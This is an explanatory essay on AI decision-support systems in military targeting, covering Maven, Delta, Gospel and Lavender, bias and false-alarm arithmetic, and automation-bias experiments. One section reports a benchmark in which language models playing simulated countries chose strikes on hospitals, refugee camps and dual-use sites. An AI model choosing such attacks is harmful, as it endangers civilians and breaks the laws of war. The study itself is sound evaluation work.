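# Bias, deskilling and loss of human autonomy in AI-assisted military decision support

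## What military decision-support systems do

A military AI decision-support system is software that uses AI to process data and present assessments, targets or plans to a person who makes the decision. Military staffs use these systems to track forces on a map, find potential targets, match weapons to them and draft plans. The United States has relied heavily on such software in its 2026 war against Iran, and Israel and Ukraine have used their own systems in Gaza and against Russia, respectively. Decision support still requires a person's approval, unlike an autonomous weapon system, which selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once activated. The ethical dispute is about how much that approval is worth when software has already determined what the person sees and in what order, and when the pace of the work leaves little time to look further.

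Commanders used computer aids long before the present wave of AI. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. A programmer wrote the rule, and the same inputs always give the same answer. Newer systems use machine learning. Developers feed a model very many examples, and training adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit them. Nobody writes down the resulting rule, so users often cannot trace how an input led to an output.

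Nadibaidze and colleagues sort the systems by their main function. Some describe a situation by collecting and displaying sensor data. Others make predictions. For example, Skynet, a US National Security Agency program, reportedly used patterns in phone records and travel to score how likely people in Pakistan were to carry messages for terrorist groups. A third group recommends courses of action for reaching a military aim. One product can do all three at once. The researchers are also wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens human decisions, which is disputed.

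### The targeting cycle and the law

Armed forces organise attacks through a targeting cycle, in which they set aims, develop and approve targets, attack them and assess the result. If the aim is to stop missile fire on a port, analysts work out what the enemy needs in order to fire (launchers, crews, fuel, radio links), look for those things, track them, and check each one against intelligence records and legal limits. A target nomination is a proposal, not yet approved, to attack a particular person, object or place. An authorised officer approves or refuses it. If it is approved, planners assign a weapon, a unit attacks, analysts judge the damage, and the cycle repeats. All this may take months for a bridge on a pre-war list, but only minutes for a launcher about to drive off.

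Very little of the work of targeting involves firing weapons. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of it, so software that never controls a weapon can still contribute to nearly every attack. Officers often describe the same work using US Air Force colonel John Boyd's "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act, then repeat). Much of the military interest in AI comes from wanting to complete this loop faster than the opponent.

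Three rules of the law of armed conflict bind everyone who works in the cycle. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets them out. States that never ratified it, including the United States and Israel, accept the core of these rules as customary law.

Distinction requires attackers to target only fighters and military objectives, and under the protocol a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian. Proportionality forbids an attack when the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Harm and advantage have no common measure, so a commander has to judge. The rule of precautions requires those who plan and approve attacks to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be protected. Courts that review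 such decisions ask what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. What the commander saw on a screen, and could have learned by checking further, therefore matters legally as well as morally.

### One truck, from sensor to strike

In a hypothetical case, a truck with a long folded frame on its bed stops beside a walled compound at dusk. A drone films it, a radar satellite passes overhead twenty minutes later, and a listening post picks up a short radio transmission from somewhere nearby. Nobody is watching any of these feeds live.

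An image-recognition model scans the drone video. It has learned from labelled pictures what a missile launcher looks like from above, and it draws a box round the truck with the label "launcher" and a confidence score of 0.87. The score measures how well the picture fits what the model learned, not the chance that an attack would be lawful. Nor is it a dependable estimate of the chance that the truck is a launcher, unless someone has tested the model on pictures from this region and season. The unit has set the software to display everything that scores above 0.80, so the truck is displayed. Long before the truck parked, the people who labelled the training pictures and whoever picked the threshold had influenced what would happen to it.

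An analyst is the first person to make a decision about this particular truck. The analyst sees a still image with the box, the label and the number, and can confirm or reject the detection, or change its label.

The software then links records from different sources, a step called fusion. It finds that the radio transmission came from within 400 metres, that a similar vehicle used the same road last week, and that a database lists the compound as an army depot, and it combines these records into a single track. In this example, nobody approves the link. The track looks just as reliable even if the database entry is ten years old or a different vehicle sent the transmission.

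The track now appears on the shared map, which militaries call the common operating picture. In the American Maven system, yellow outlines mark potential targets and blue ones mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Officers at several headquarters see the same yellow outline, but few of them will open the video it is based on.

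A targeting officer opens the entry and finds coordinates, one picture, the score and a short summary drafted by a language model, which lists "probable launcher, known depot, associated signal." The officer could ask for more surveillance but nominates the truck as a target. The software then ranks the courses of action. An armed drone already overhead could strike in four minutes, rocket artillery in nine, and a jet with a larger bomb in twenty-five. The software shows an estimate of the damage to surrounding buildings beside each option.

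The approving commander sees the nomination, the ranked options and the damage estimates, and has a legal adviser available. The commander may approve, choose a lower-ranked option, ask for another look or refuse. If the commander approves, a crew fires. The software then uses the damage report to update the target list.

Suppose the truck was a drilling rig on its way to dig a well. The analyst might have noticed the mistake in the picture, the targeting officer might have asked who currently uses the compound, and the commander might have asked for ten more minutes of video. But each person saw less raw material and more summary than the one before, and had more reason to believe that someone had already checked. Nadibaidze and colleagues conclude that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee any particular quality of human involvement, especially when many people and several systems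 pass work along a chain.

### Maven, Delta, Gospel and Lavender

The best documented product is the Maven Smart System, which the US government owns and Palantir develops. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 to have algorithms search drone video for possible targets. Google supplied early technology and left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir has since built a command platform. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) relays a March 2026 description of it by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. By his account, Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, electronic communications and other sources into one picture, identifies the friendly unit best placed to strike, and proposes an attack route and munitions. A commander gets from target to strike by clicking inside one program, where staffs used to consult eight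 or nine. *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (GZERO Media, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 179 data feeds from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a history of the project.

Maven has also included language models since late 2024. Users can ask it to list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance, Klare writes. Manson says that the system could process around 1,000 targets a day before language models were added and 5,000 afterwards. In March, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, who heads the agency that ran Maven until this year, spoke of 1,000 recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. The last two figures are consistent only if they count different things, and neither comes with a definition of a "target" or a "recommendation".

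The model in that layer was at first Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to remove its safeguards, citing mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 5 October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, says that models from xAI, OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have taken over and that the change did not disrupt operations, according to the French outlet Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*. After the change, staff could not assume that anything they had learned about one model's typical errors applied to its successors.

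Use of Maven has spread beyond specialists. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September. A licence of 1 October opened the system to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). In a March letter, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had ordered that Maven become a "program of record", with stable long-term funding, by the end of September (Reuters report in Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System*, 2026). The letter also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which the department renamed the Super Intelligence Office in November (Newsroom America).

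US officials have confirmed much of this, but only gradually. In March Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said only that his people used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data. In April Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that Cooper's command had not named Maven and that she knew of its role from her own reporting. Harper reports that by September Stanley was openly crediting Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. The evidence that Claude was used in operations against Iran comes from people who spoke to Manson and the BBC, most of them unnamed. Palantir and the US military say that a human selects and approves every target, but no public record lets an outsider check this for each strike.

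Ukraine's Delta is a shared digital map of the battlefield, which the Ukrainian defence ministry discusses openly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) group it with two other Ukrainian systems, GisArta and Kropyva, as tools that gather sensor data, let troops query it and offer algorithm-generated recommendations.

Much less official information is available about the Israeli systems. Israel's military has acknowledged that it uses Gospel to produce targets quickly, but the public knows mostly from journalists that Gospel chiefly proposes buildings and other structures. Journalists also revealed Lavender, describing it in 2024 as software that rates people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The military responded that it is a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack. Kahn and colleagues think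 early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on each Lavender target were probably wrong. In their view, its use reflected the confidence levels that human commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the key factor would be the same setting that determined whether the invented truck appeared on a screen.

### The case for using them

One argument for these systems is that militaries collect more material than their staff can review. Nadibaidze and colleagues report that US drones in the Middle East had recorded more than 4 million hours of video by 2019. Watching it all once would take 2,000 analysts a full working year. Terrill reports that, according to defence officials, Maven now processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 10,000 people, each reading 600 pages a day. No staff will ever be that large, so without software most of the material goes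 unread. The unread pages may include a report that the army has left a depot and a clinic has moved in.

These systems can also reduce the number of people needed for targeting. With about 20 people using Maven, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had needed more than 2,000. Kahn and colleagues cite this comparison from a 2024 study by Probasco. The result is striking, but somewhat less so because the two cells worked two decades apart and Kahn and colleagues give no error rate for either. Sankar, whose company sells the software, claims a still larger gain. He says planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours.

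Speed has military value because launchers move and opponents adapt. Cooper said that leaders can decide "faster than the enemy can react". A force that gives up decision-support tools while its enemy keeps them may lose units to attacks it would otherwise have seen coming, and any moral assessment of the tools should count those losses too.

Some of the people behind Maven worked on it because they were frustrated by earlier wars. Manson told Hendrix that Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project day to day, had been an intelligence officer while roadside bombs were killing and maiming Americans, and could not get even basic records of the bombs into usable form. She said the United States had enormous firepower but could not always aim it at the right place.

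The humanitarian argument for decision-support systems is that many wrongful strikes begin when the person deciding does not know something that others in the organisation do. Software can keep no-strike zones on the map that everyone uses, check a proposed target against more records than an analyst could open, and estimate the damage from each available weapon so that a commander can choose a less destructive one. The legal duty to take all feasible precautions also grows as these tools make more precautions feasible, so an army that could have run an easy check and did not is harder to excuse. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reported that Palantir put civilian protection at the centre of its public case in November 2026.

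This argument depends on whether a force uses the time it saves to examine each target for longer or to attack more targets, since the software permits either. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, The Intercept's Shabibi (2026) disputes that Maven has delivered the promised benefit and finds no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

### Klaus's list

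Public debate about military AI long focused on autonomous weapons. In *Transcending weapon systems*, a 2024 post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, Matthias Klaus argued that decision-support systems deserve at least as much scrutiny, because they can influence how commanders use both autonomous weapons and human fighters. He listed seven ethical challenges, and his list is still a useful overview of the field. He described most of the challenges as possibilities, cited reports from actual wars only for bias, and gave no measurements.

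The first risk Klaus lists is bias in training data, which could lead target-recognition software to misclassify certain people or groups as legitimate targets. He mentions reports from drone warfare of people attacked largely because of their apparent tribal affiliation. The next is a lack of explainability, because staff who cannot find out why a system proposes a plan may also be unable to find its mistakes. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. Klaus worries about it most when the output is what the user was hoping for.

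By human autonomy, Klaus chiefly means the autonomy of soldiers at the front. A system that sends each soldier detailed orders on a visor, with routes, targets and methods, would undercut Auftragstaktik, the German tradition of stating the aim and letting subordinates choose the means. Deskilling is the loss of a professional skill through lack of practice after a machine takes over the task. It threatens the command staff, who may need their old skills when the system fails. Klaus extends the concept to courage and mercy, which he thinks also need practice.

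Success would create what he calls acceleration pressure. Once working fast becomes normal for a staff, an officer who wants to stop and verify holds everyone up, and colleagues may say so.

The last item is human dignity. Planning software can calculate attrition rates and the likely number of soldiers and civilians injured or killed. Klaus concedes that armies already estimate collateral damage with simple computer tools, but he objects to going much further. He argues that soldiers accept that they may die under a commander who has weighed the consequences, and that neither they, the enemy, nor nearby civilians should become data points in an algorithm's cost-benefit analysis.

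## Bias in the data and the models

Data bias, the first item on Klaus's list, is systematic error against a group or kind of case, caused by a system's data, labels or design. If a model mislabels one harmless truck in a hundred as a launcher, and those trucks have nothing in common, the error is random, and pictures from another angle or day will usually correct it. If the model labels most trucks correctly but mislabels one drilling rig in five, it is biased against drilling rigs, and more pictures of the same rig will mostly produce the same wrong label.

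Faults other than bias can kill the same people. An outdated record, the fault reported in the case of Minab in Iran, was once correct, but nobody updated it when the facts changed. Automation bias, despite its name, is a fault of the user. Each fault needs its own remedy, since retraining a model does not correct an outdated database entry. Outdated records can also combine with bias. If a force updates its records every month for some districts and every five years for others, the outdated records create a bias against people in the neglected districts.

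Researchers disagree about whether the word "bias" implies a fault. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024), a background paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a neutral usage in which any leaning counts as bias, so a self-driving car trained in London is biased towards London. In the other usage, bias means unfair treatment of a group. Governments that raise the issue usually mean unfairness, and SIPRI's longer report from August 2025, *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, adopts that meaning. It covers systems that unintentionally favour or disfavour people in a systemic and unfair way. The choice of definition affects what developers try to fix. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would call an update an improvement if it reduced errors overall,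 even if the remaining errors fell mostly on one minority.

### Where bias gets in

Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, warn that bias is likely to take subtler forms than policy debates suggest. Cleaning up the training data would remove only some of it. Bode and Bhila (2024), in *The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems*, identify how bias can enter a system at every stage, from the choice of its data to the review after its use.

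Bias in the data starts with where forces point their sensors. Suppose two valleys each hide 50 fighters, but drones spend four times as long over one as over the other. If the force finds 40 fighters in the closely watched valley and 10 in the other, its records will show one dangerous valley and one fairly quiet one, even though every entry is true. Blanchard and Bruun make the same point about places and groups that forces have long watched more than others. A data set that accurately describes past targeting can still pass on this skew. Civilian sources add other skews. SIPRI gives the example of media coverage that has put more images of dark-skinned than of white-skinned terrorists online. Blanchard and Bruun imagine software that learns what a protected building looks like from Western churches.

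Someone then has to label the material, and confirmed examples are scarce. Skynet, a program that scored people in Pakistan as possible couriers, had only a few known couriers to learn from, Nadibaidze and colleagues note. It gave a high score to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, the head of Al Jazeera's Islamabad office, whose travel and phone calls resembled a courier's because he was meeting contacts and reporting. Some critics call this a failure, while others, including the National Security Agency, saw the algorithm as working as designed. Both views can be right, since the program did find someone who moved like a courier but had too few labeled examples to distinguish couriers from a reporter who interviews the same people.

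Labels can also carry the prejudices of the people who write them. Bode and Bhila describe how a system could treat any devout Muslim as an extremist because its developers made that assumption. They add that Maven began as a tool to help label data for the campaign against Islamic State, so its developers had particular groups in mind from the start. They do not trace a wrongful strike to either the developers' assumptions or Maven's original purpose.

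Nobody can see from the air whether a man belongs to an armed group, so designers use proxies, which are things they can measure instead. Age, sex, dress, tribe and patterns of movement can all become proxies for being a fighter. SIPRI discusses two others, prepaid phone cards and groups of men carrying weapons. But in some communities civilians commonly use prepaid phones, and men go armed together to hunt or to mark a festival. Someone with a disability who shouts or does not respond to a warning can also trigger an alert if the training data has few examples of such behaviour.

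Deleting a sensitive attribute such as tribe from the data does not prevent bias. Blanchard and Bruun warn that models find patterns their developers are unlikely to notice, and a model may still infer tribe from villages, dialects and call records. Buildings are also hard to classify when their military status depends on how people use them. A purpose-built weapons store may have a recognisable shape, but a temporary command post may be an ordinary house with unusual comings and goings. Software that lacks local examples could mistake religious gatherings for military activity.

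A flagging threshold can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in who gets flagged. In the example of the truck beside the compound, the unit displayed everything that scored above 0.80. Suppose harmless trucks score around 0.40 in most provinces, but around 0.70 in a province where farmers haul long irrigation pipes. The same threshold will produce far more false alarms for the farmers' trucks. If the unit lowers it to catch more launchers, most of the additional false alarms will also involve those trucks.

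Conditions where software is used may also differ from those in its training data. Software trained on data from the countryside may do badly in a city, and software that suited the city before the war may not suit it a year later, when people have fled and many of those who stayed have injuries. SIPRI cites figures showing that the share of people with disabilities can rise from about 16 percent in peacetime to as much as 30 percent in a conflict.

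A system's own results can become its new training data. In Bode and Bhila's example, a system repeatedly flags people of a particular sex and appearance from one neighbourhood. Without correction, it comes to treat everyone there who fits that description as a threat.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose a military force uses a system to identify fighters in a population of 1,000,000 adults, of whom 10,000 are fighters. The system finds 90 percent of the fighters and has a false-positive rate of 1 percent, so it wrongly flags one civilian in a hundred. It therefore flags 9,000 fighters and 9,900 of the 990,000 civilians. Precision, the share of flagged people who are fighters, is 9,000 out of 18,900, or 47.6 percent, so more than half the people flagged are civilians. So far, this example assumes that the system's error rates are the same for every group.

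The reason is the base rate, the share of fighters in the population. Civilians outnumber fighters 99 to one, so a small error rate among civilians produces more names than a high success rate among fighters. If 100,000 of the million were fighters, the same software's precision would be 90.9 percent. A good result in a test full of soldiers is therefore little evidence of how the system would perform in a city. A single reported error rate, such as the one for Lavender, is also hard to interpret without knowing whether it is a share of all civilians or of the list.

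Now suppose that 90,000 of the civilians belong to a minority whose everyday behaviour resembles the system's cues, and that their false-positive rate is 4 percent while everyone else's stays at 1 percent. Suppose also that, as in the table, about one adult in a hundred is a fighter in both populations.

| | Minority | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians | 90,000 | 900,000 | 990,000 |
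| Civilians flagged | 3,600 | 9,000 | 12,600 |
| Fighters | 900 | 9,100 | 10,000 |
| Fighters flagged | 810 | 8,190 | 9,000 |
| Precision | 18.4% | 47.6% | 41.7% |

The minority makes up 9 percent of the civilians but 29 percent of the false alarms. Overall precision falls to 41.7 percent. For members of the minority it is 18.4 percent, which means that about four in five of those on the list are there by mistake. Yet a tester who looked only at the whole population would see the false-positive rate rise from 1 percent to about 1.3 percent, and might well pass the system.

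Feedback can carry these errors into the next model. If the force in the same example records every flagged person as a fighter, its data will list 4.9 percent of the minority and 1.9 percent of everyone else as fighters, when the true share is about 1 percent in both groups. A new model trained on that data would start from the false assumption that members of the minority are more than two and a half times as likely as others to be fighters.

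### Civilians missing from the estimate

Biased systems can also fail to account for some people. SIPRI considers this risk particularly acute for decision-support systems, because any judgement of proportionality needs an estimate of how many civilians are present. Software that infers their presence from phone activity will miss people without phones. Image recognition may fail to pick out someone in a wheelchair if the training pictures contained no wheelchairs, and an injury estimate based on male bodies may be wrong for women and children. When the estimate is too low, the attack looks more proportionate than it is.

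SIPRI drew many of its examples from a workshop in Stockholm in February 2025, where 15 invited experts worked through hypothetical cases. It lists the International Committee of the Red Cross, Palantir, OpenAI and governments among those represented. The workshop produced informed judgement about what could go wrong, without measured error rates from systems in use.

Whether a biased attack is unlawful depends largely on what the attacker could have foreseen. SIPRI argues that negligence with data, such as collecting it only from Western media or leaving out whole sections of the population, could breach the duty to take precautions even if nobody intended harm. On this reading, the duty already applies when the software is being designed, months or years before an attack.

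Lawyers have not settled whether discrimination in targeting is a violation in its own right. Bode and Bhila hold that the law of armed conflict clearly forbids adverse distinction (worse treatment on grounds such as race, sex or religion) and that algorithmic bias tends to produce it. SIPRI agrees that the ban protects prisoners and others in a force's hands, but considers it unsettled whether the ban also covers the choice of targets. If investigators examine attacks one at a time, each attack that began with one of the minority's 3,600 false alarms may look like an honest mistake. If the ban covered targeting, they would have a reason to examine the pattern across attacks.

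### A test of language models

Language models can introduce bias later, when they draft courses of action. They are trained on large amounts of text and may favour some kinds of target without anyone intending it. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, measured such tendencies in OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1. In each simulation, six copies of one model played six unnamed countries in a 14-turn air conflict. On every turn, each country could choose three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to air strikes. Drinkall set the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, and ran each model ten times per region, for 90 runs in all.

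Five of the available actions were strikes on purely civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 of these per run, GPT-4o 1.50 and Gemini 0.90, though only the difference between LLaMA and Gemini was statistically significant. LLaMA chose at least one in 66.7 percent of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in 16.7 percent. Each run allowed up to 252 choices, with six countries making up to three on each of 14 turns, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes were only about 1.4 percent of the possible total.

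All three models often chose dual-use targets, such as ports and power stations, which serve both civilians and armed forces. They averaged between 14.77 and 17.43 such strikes per run, with no significant difference between the models. Drinkall gave every civilian or dual-use strike a casualty value based on past events, from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential city. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. A test that stopped after a few turns would have missed most of this rise.

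In Drinkall's benchmark, region had no significant effect on civilian strikes, but there were a few differences for dual-use targets. Compared with the South China Sea, Gemini struck these targets 82 percent more often in the Middle East and 56 percent more often in Eastern Europe, and LLaMA struck them 48 percent more often in Eastern Europe. But ten runs per region are too few to detect small differences. Drinkall also left the countries unnamed, so the models had no nationality or religion to respond to. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence for or against regional bias. It is better evidence that the choice of model affects which targets a planner sees.

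Drinkall offers the results as an illustration, and the study's design limits what anyone can conclude about a real headquarters. Half the options were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to choose them. The models were commercial versions without the adaptations a military might make. No human officers played the same scenario, so the study cannot show whether people would have done better.

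### Are human analysts less biased?

Defenders of decision-support systems often reply, correctly, that people are biased too. Human bias is also long-standing. Blanchard and Bruun cite earlier research on forces that presumed men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Analysts also get tired, disagree with one another and cannot always explain their own judgements.

One advantage of software over human analysts is that a tester can run it on the same material as often as necessary. The tester can take 10,000 pictures of men in a street, change only their clothes, and compare which ones the software flags. A human analyst given the same test would soon notice what was going on. If the audit finds a gap between groups, developers can adjust the threshold or retrain the model, and every user gets the correction with the next update, which is much easier than changing the habits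 of a whole headquarters.

Scale can also make bias worse. In *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI* (2025), the disarmament campaigner Ray Acheson accepts that bias is human but argues that AI amplifies it. A prejudiced analyst affects the files they handle, and a colleague may object. If every analyst uses the same model, they all get the same mistakes, and a second opinion from another headquarters with the same software adds very little.

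Direct comparisons of people and software are rare. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite one from Bloomberg, in which analysts of the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84 percent of the time. Maven was correct 60 percent of the time, and 30 percent in cloud or snow. The figures predate the current version of Maven, concern tanks rather than people and leave out false alarms. Still, the drop in bad weather is a systematic failure on one kind of case that an average would have hidden. A system's bias and its users' bias may also not stay separate. Bode and Bhila point to research suggesting that people can absorb a system's bias and continue to show it after they stop using the system.

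The argument from auditing holds when a force has measured the system's error rates for each relevant group against independent ground truth, meaning evidence of who was a fighter that came neither from the system nor from the assumptions behind it. With 500 known civilians from the minority in the example, a tester would expect about 20 false alarms at a rate of 4 percent and only 5 at a rate of 1 percent, so the two rates are fairly easy to tell apart. It is much harder to find 500 people in a war zone whom the tester can be sure are civilians without relying on the same phone records and informers that supplied the training data.

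Hospitals can often use a biopsy to check whether an AI correctly identified a tumour in a scan. It can be harder to check whether an AI correctly identified a fighter, because a strike may destroy the evidence and the attacking force may never reach the site. If the force then counts the dead as fighters because the system flagged them, auditors will find the system accurate even if it was wrong. Nobody follows up most of the people the system never flagged, so the force does not learn how many fighters the system missed. Error rates from last year also stop applying as fighters change their phones and routes and civilians flee.

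Commercial secrecy about training data makes the problem worse. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to its training data, but SIPRI could not establish how many states take that position. Better data on local minorities may also require closer surveillance of them. Some technical experts doubt that anyone can adequately audit machine learning, because it is so opaque. Opacity does not prevent all testing, since a tester can count false alarms by group without knowing how the model produced them. It is a more serious obstacle when an investigator needs to find out why the model flagged a particular person.

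An army can come closest to meeting the conditions with equipment, because it can photograph its own tanks and captured ones in every season, and later imagery may show what a strike hit. The conditions are hardest to meet for people out of uniform, for whom mistakes about identity also do the most harm. Even after a perfect audit, someone would still have to decide which cues a force may use. *Falling under the radar* (Bode, 2024) argues that bias is as much a social problem as a technical one and needs more than technical solutions. If developers brought the minority's false-positive rate down to 1 percent, the system in the example would still flag 9,900 civilians, some of them perhaps because of the type of phone they own.

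SIPRI recommends that users check a system's output against other sources. If an officer who knows the district well clears nine in ten of the wrongly flagged civilians, the 12,600 false alarms fall to 1,260. The minority still makes up 29 percent of these if the officer judges everyone equally well, and more if the officer does not speak its language. If the officer's only other source is a report based on the same phone data, most of the 12,600 will stay on the list.

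## Relying too much or too little on the machine

An officer who knows the district can clear wrongly flagged civilians, but only if they doubt the software enough to check its list. If they doubt it too much, they will reject correct warnings along with the false alarms. The opposite of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is good.

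Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a targeting officer nominates a drilling rig because the software labelled it a launcher. In an error of omission, a person misses something because the software did not flag it. If a clinic has moved into an old depot and nobody has updated the record (the kind of fault reported at Minab), the map shows no protected site there. An officer who takes the missing marker as proof that nobody there needs protecting makes an error of omission.

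French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe two older experiments in which people relied too much on automation. Linda Skitka and her colleagues put people in a flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid. Those with the aid noticed only 59 percent of the problems it failed to announce, while those without it noticed 97 percent of them. The researchers had warned participants that the aid could be wrong and that the other instruments were always right. In a small NASA study from 1992, an automated checklist advised crews to shut down engine 1, although the ordinary gauges showed worse damage to engine 2. Three-quarters of the crews with the automated checklist shut down engine 1, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings showed that the crews with the automated checklist tended to discuss much less information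 before deciding.

Participants in both experiments had better evidence in front of them and did not use it. But acting on a machine's wrong advice is not always automation bias. If software is right 99 times in 100 and an officer has no better source, following it the one time it is wrong may not show bad judgement.

Calibrated reliance, the ideal between these two failings, means relying on a system as much as its accuracy in the case at hand warrants. Suppose tests show that a system identifies launchers correctly 95 percent of the time in open desert by day, but 60 percent of the time in a town at dusk. A calibrated officer accepts the desert detections after a brief look and treats the town detections as leads to investigate. An officer who gives every detection the same moderate trust may be about right on average, but wastes time in the desert and takes too much risk in the town.

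A commander can calibrate trust in a system only if somebody knows how accurate it is. When the targets are people out of uniform, often nobody knows, so telling the commander to trust the system "appropriately" is of little use.

Algorithm aversion can also cause harm, because some of a machine's advice is a warning against striking. An officer who has seen twenty mistaken warnings that a building is a hospital may dismiss the correct one. Aversion may still seem the safer failing, since an officer who rejects a target nomination spares whoever is there. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people blame others less for harmful inaction than for harmful action, and they think this has helped keep attention on automation bias.

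### Why better software can get less scrutiny

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. A plausible reason is that checking takes effort and is only useful when it finds a mistake. An analyst who finds a mislabelled truck every ten minutes keeps checking, but one who has just confirmed 500 correct labels has learned that checking is usually a waste of time. When a wrong label does appear, it has the same box and the same kind of score as the correct ones. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to see, since developers tend to fix the obvious ones first.

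In a hypothetical example, an older version of the software mislabels 100 out of 1,000 vehicles. Analysts catch 80 of the mistakes, so 20 get through. A new version mislabels only 20. Because the analysts now see a mistake just once in every 50 vehicles, they grow less watchful and catch two, so 18 get through. The software makes 80 percent fewer errors, but the number reaching the commander has fallen by only 10 percent. If the analysts had still caught half of the new version's mistakes, ten would have got through. Better software can make the whole arrangement safer, but testing the software alone cannot show by how much, because the result also depends on the share of errors that people miss.

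### An experiment with 9,000 adults

Experiments on automation bias have rarely involved military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tried to fill that gap in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, a study of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. It appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024.

Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with parts of each hidden and seven or ten seconds to decide. After most of their answers, they received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their minds. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also told some respondents that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and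 others that the adviser was still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. Their model predicts that people with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with somewhat higher scores and 16 percent for those with the highest. The researchers interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

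That curve is suggestive, but it counts changes to right and wrong answers alike. The drop to 16 percent could mean that people with more background judged the advice better or that they were more stubborn. Among respondents who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose with background from about 50 to nearly 70 percent, which favours better judgement. The top of the curve also rests on few people, since about three-quarters of respondents scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

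### The West Point study

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 students on a compulsory international relations course, offered them a little extra credit, and got 236 complete responses. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because a careful look at the picture was enough to settle the answer in those rounds.

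Cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. The study gives this result in two forms, with different denominators.

| | Counted among | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | All easier rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| The same, adjusted for differences between the groups | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong (870 in total) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
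| Did not follow correct AI advice | All easier rounds with AI advice (516 and 1,592) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The figures in the top row are low partly because, judging by the counts, they include the rounds in which the AI was right, so nobody could follow wrong advice. The adjusted figures describe the risk better. When the AI was wrong, its advice led to errors in about one in twelve of the cadets' answers and more than one in six of the public's.

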